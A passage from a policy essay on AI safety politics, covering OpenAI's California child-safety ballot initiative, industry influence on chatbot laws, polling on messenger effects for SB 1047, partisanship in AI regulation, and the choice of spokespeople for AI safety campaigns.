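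Other child safety advocates weren't reassured. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* describes a letter to lawmakers from two groups, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California. The groups objected that the measure protected children only from "severe harms", which left out emotional distress caused by a chatbot. John Bennett of CITED complained that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI without the advocates who had been working with him, and warned that the two-thirds requirement would make the law hard to strengthen as the technology changed.

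In March a wider coalition, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), asked OpenAI to withdraw the initiative. The coalition wrote in its letter, "A company with this record does not get to write the rules" (quoted in EPIC, 2026). By then at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations linked to ChatGPT. The coalition also objected to the initiative's text, including its limits on families' ability to sue, but the quoted sentence was about OpenAI's record and would have applied equally to a stronger measure from the company.

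Neither initiative reached the ballot, because both missed their deadlines for collecting the required 546,651 signatures. The Secretary of State's list notes that another failed measure had reached a quarter of the signatures it needed, but has no such note for these two, which suggests that their backers stopped collecting early. As a result, there was no vote to test whether Common Sense Media's reputation would have outweighed voters' distrust of OpenAI.

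The legislature instead passed a law named after Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents had sued OpenAI after his suicide. OpenAI's December initiative had looked like an attempt at capture, because it mostly repeated existing law and could have canceled a stricter measure, but in August OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in support of a bill that included independent audits. The law also made companies liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions.

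OpenAI may have come to believe that stronger rules were right, or it may have feared even stricter ones. Some advocates suspected that it had approached Common Sense Media to avoid an outright ban on young users. If so, it succeeded, since teenagers can still use ChatGPT. OpenAI stressed in its letter that AI "is not social media". On the day Newsom signed Adam's Law, he also signed a law that requires social media companies to drop "addictive" features for users under 16 or keep those users out.

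Forlini reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part in the negotiations, and that Anthropic won an exemption because it doesn't allow users under 18. This is reasonable if the company really keeps minors out, but otherwise it is a loophole. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that, in other cases, companies have tried to shape state chatbot rules to exempt key products. Lawmakers have good reasons to consult the companies, which know how their systems work. A better sign of capture than consultation is a draft that becomes weaker after the companies comment on it, without a reason outsiders can check.

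### Naming the backers of SB 1047

A 2024 poll written by the AI Policy Institute and Dean Ball provides some evidence that messengers affected support for SB 1047, an AI safety bill. Respondents heard a short argument from each side and said whether they supported the bill. They then heard more arguments and said which side they agreed with more. After that, they were given the names of people and organizations on both sides and asked again.

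| Question | All likely voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose, with arguments | 62% to 25% | 68% support | 53% support |
| Agree more with supporters or opponents, with arguments | 54% to 28% | 61% to 24% | 46% to 35% |
| Agree more with supporters or opponents, with named backers | 48% to 33% | 50% to 32% | 47% to 38% |

The second and third questions are the closest match because both were about agreement, while the first was about support. The bill's lead fell by 11 points from the second to the third.

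Almost all of that change came from Democrats, whose agreement with supporters of the bill fell by 11 points while Republicans' rose by one. The names could explain this. The opponents included two prominent Democrats, Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed. The supporters included Elon Musk, who had endorsed Donald Trump two months earlier. A Democrat who knew little about the bill might reasonably have trusted Pelosi's judgment more than Musk's.

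But the arguments changed along with the names. In the second question, opponents said that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry, that laws should deal with current harms, and that the national government should handle long-term risks. In the third, opponents said that vague and burdensome rules would hurt startups and slow innovation. Some Democrats may have found the new arguments more convincing. Each person also answered all the questions in turn, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones.

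The result suggests a messenger effect but doesn't prove one. It also can't show which name mattered, because each list mixed several kinds of messenger. The supporters included Musk, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Los Angeles Times and a labor union. To measure the effect, a pollster would need to give everyone the same arguments and show the names to a randomly chosen half.

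### Is AI safety becoming a party issue?

If Pelosi's name swayed Democrats on SB 1047, Trump's could sway Republicans on federal rules. So far, the gaps between the parties are fairly small, and majorities of both want more regulation. In Navigator's October poll, 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 56% of independents wanted it. If people were simply following party leaders, independents would more likely fall between the two parties, as they did when Navigator asked whether people were more anxious than hopeful (46% of Democrats, 39% of independents and 34% of Republicans were).

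Party leaders influence opinion most when they send clear and opposite signals, but they haven't done so on AI. In mid-September Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax. By November he was saying the risks were manageable and he was open to guardrails. A loyal Republican could quote him in favor of safety testing or against it. Other politicians have also taken positions unexpected for their party. Senator Blackburn and seventeen Republican governors defended state AI laws, while Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047.

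Navigator's poll, which came about three weeks after Trump's hoax post, showed that the post had not turned most Republicans against regulation. It may still have weakened their support, but the polls on the pace of AI are only weak evidence of that.

The risk will grow if the new Democratic Congress passes a safety bill and Trump vetoes it. Republicans who favor testing in general would then have to choose between the policy and their party's leader. The effect could be large, since Democrats and Republicans differed far more on Annenberg's question comparing Kamala Harris with Trump on AI than on its question about regulation itself. Campaigners could reduce the risk by finding prominent Republican sponsors before the public sees testing as a Democratic idea.

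### Spokespeople from outside technology

Some advocates think AI safety needs different messengers. John Sherman, a former television producer who now warns the public about AI, told Transformer that the movement should build "an army of surrogates who are regular people" to speak in their own communities. Alex McCoy of Humans First wants people whom AI has already harmed to lead campaigns, because he thinks they will fight hardest.

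Transformer describes a March 2026 AI safety protest in San Francisco where the crowd was mostly men and nearly all white. Women are more worried about AI than men are, but few of them work in AI safety. Many of the field's leading figures also have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through quantitative reasoning. Some people in Washington distrust effective altruism, and most people elsewhere have never heard of it. Akshyae Singh, who trains online video creators to talk about AI safety, says the public usually reacts with "Who are you guys?"

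Speakers from outside technology would have fewer obvious reasons to exaggerate and more in common with their audiences. But they would often know less about the subject, and opponents could exploit their mistakes. Anton Leicht considers expert credibility one of the movement's main strengths and worries that a badly run popular campaign would damage it.

Spokespeople who speak more freely than a company or think tank would allow may be more persuasive, but they are also more likely to say something that discredits the cause. Sherman's own career shows this risk. The Center for AI Safety hired him as its director of public engagement in 2025 and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later. Transformer reports that podcast clips had surfaced in which he said people should respond to the AI race by burning down the companies' labs. He said he regretted the language and had meant that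 the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

Independent experts may be another option, because Navigator found that people trusted them more than any other group to regulate AI. A professor or a retired government scientist who takes no money from AI companies could have both knowledge and a believable motive. However, Navigator asked whom people would trust to regulate AI, not whom they would listen to, and the answers could easily differ. A voter might want a scientist to run the tests but be persuaded more by a neighbor who explains why the tests matter.

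Singh complains that people in AI safety rarely try anything without concrete proof that it works. For the choice of speaker, that proof would be easy to get. A campaign could record a nurse, a computer scientist and an AI executive reading the same script, show each recording to a random third of an audience, and compare how many people in each group then wrote to their representative.
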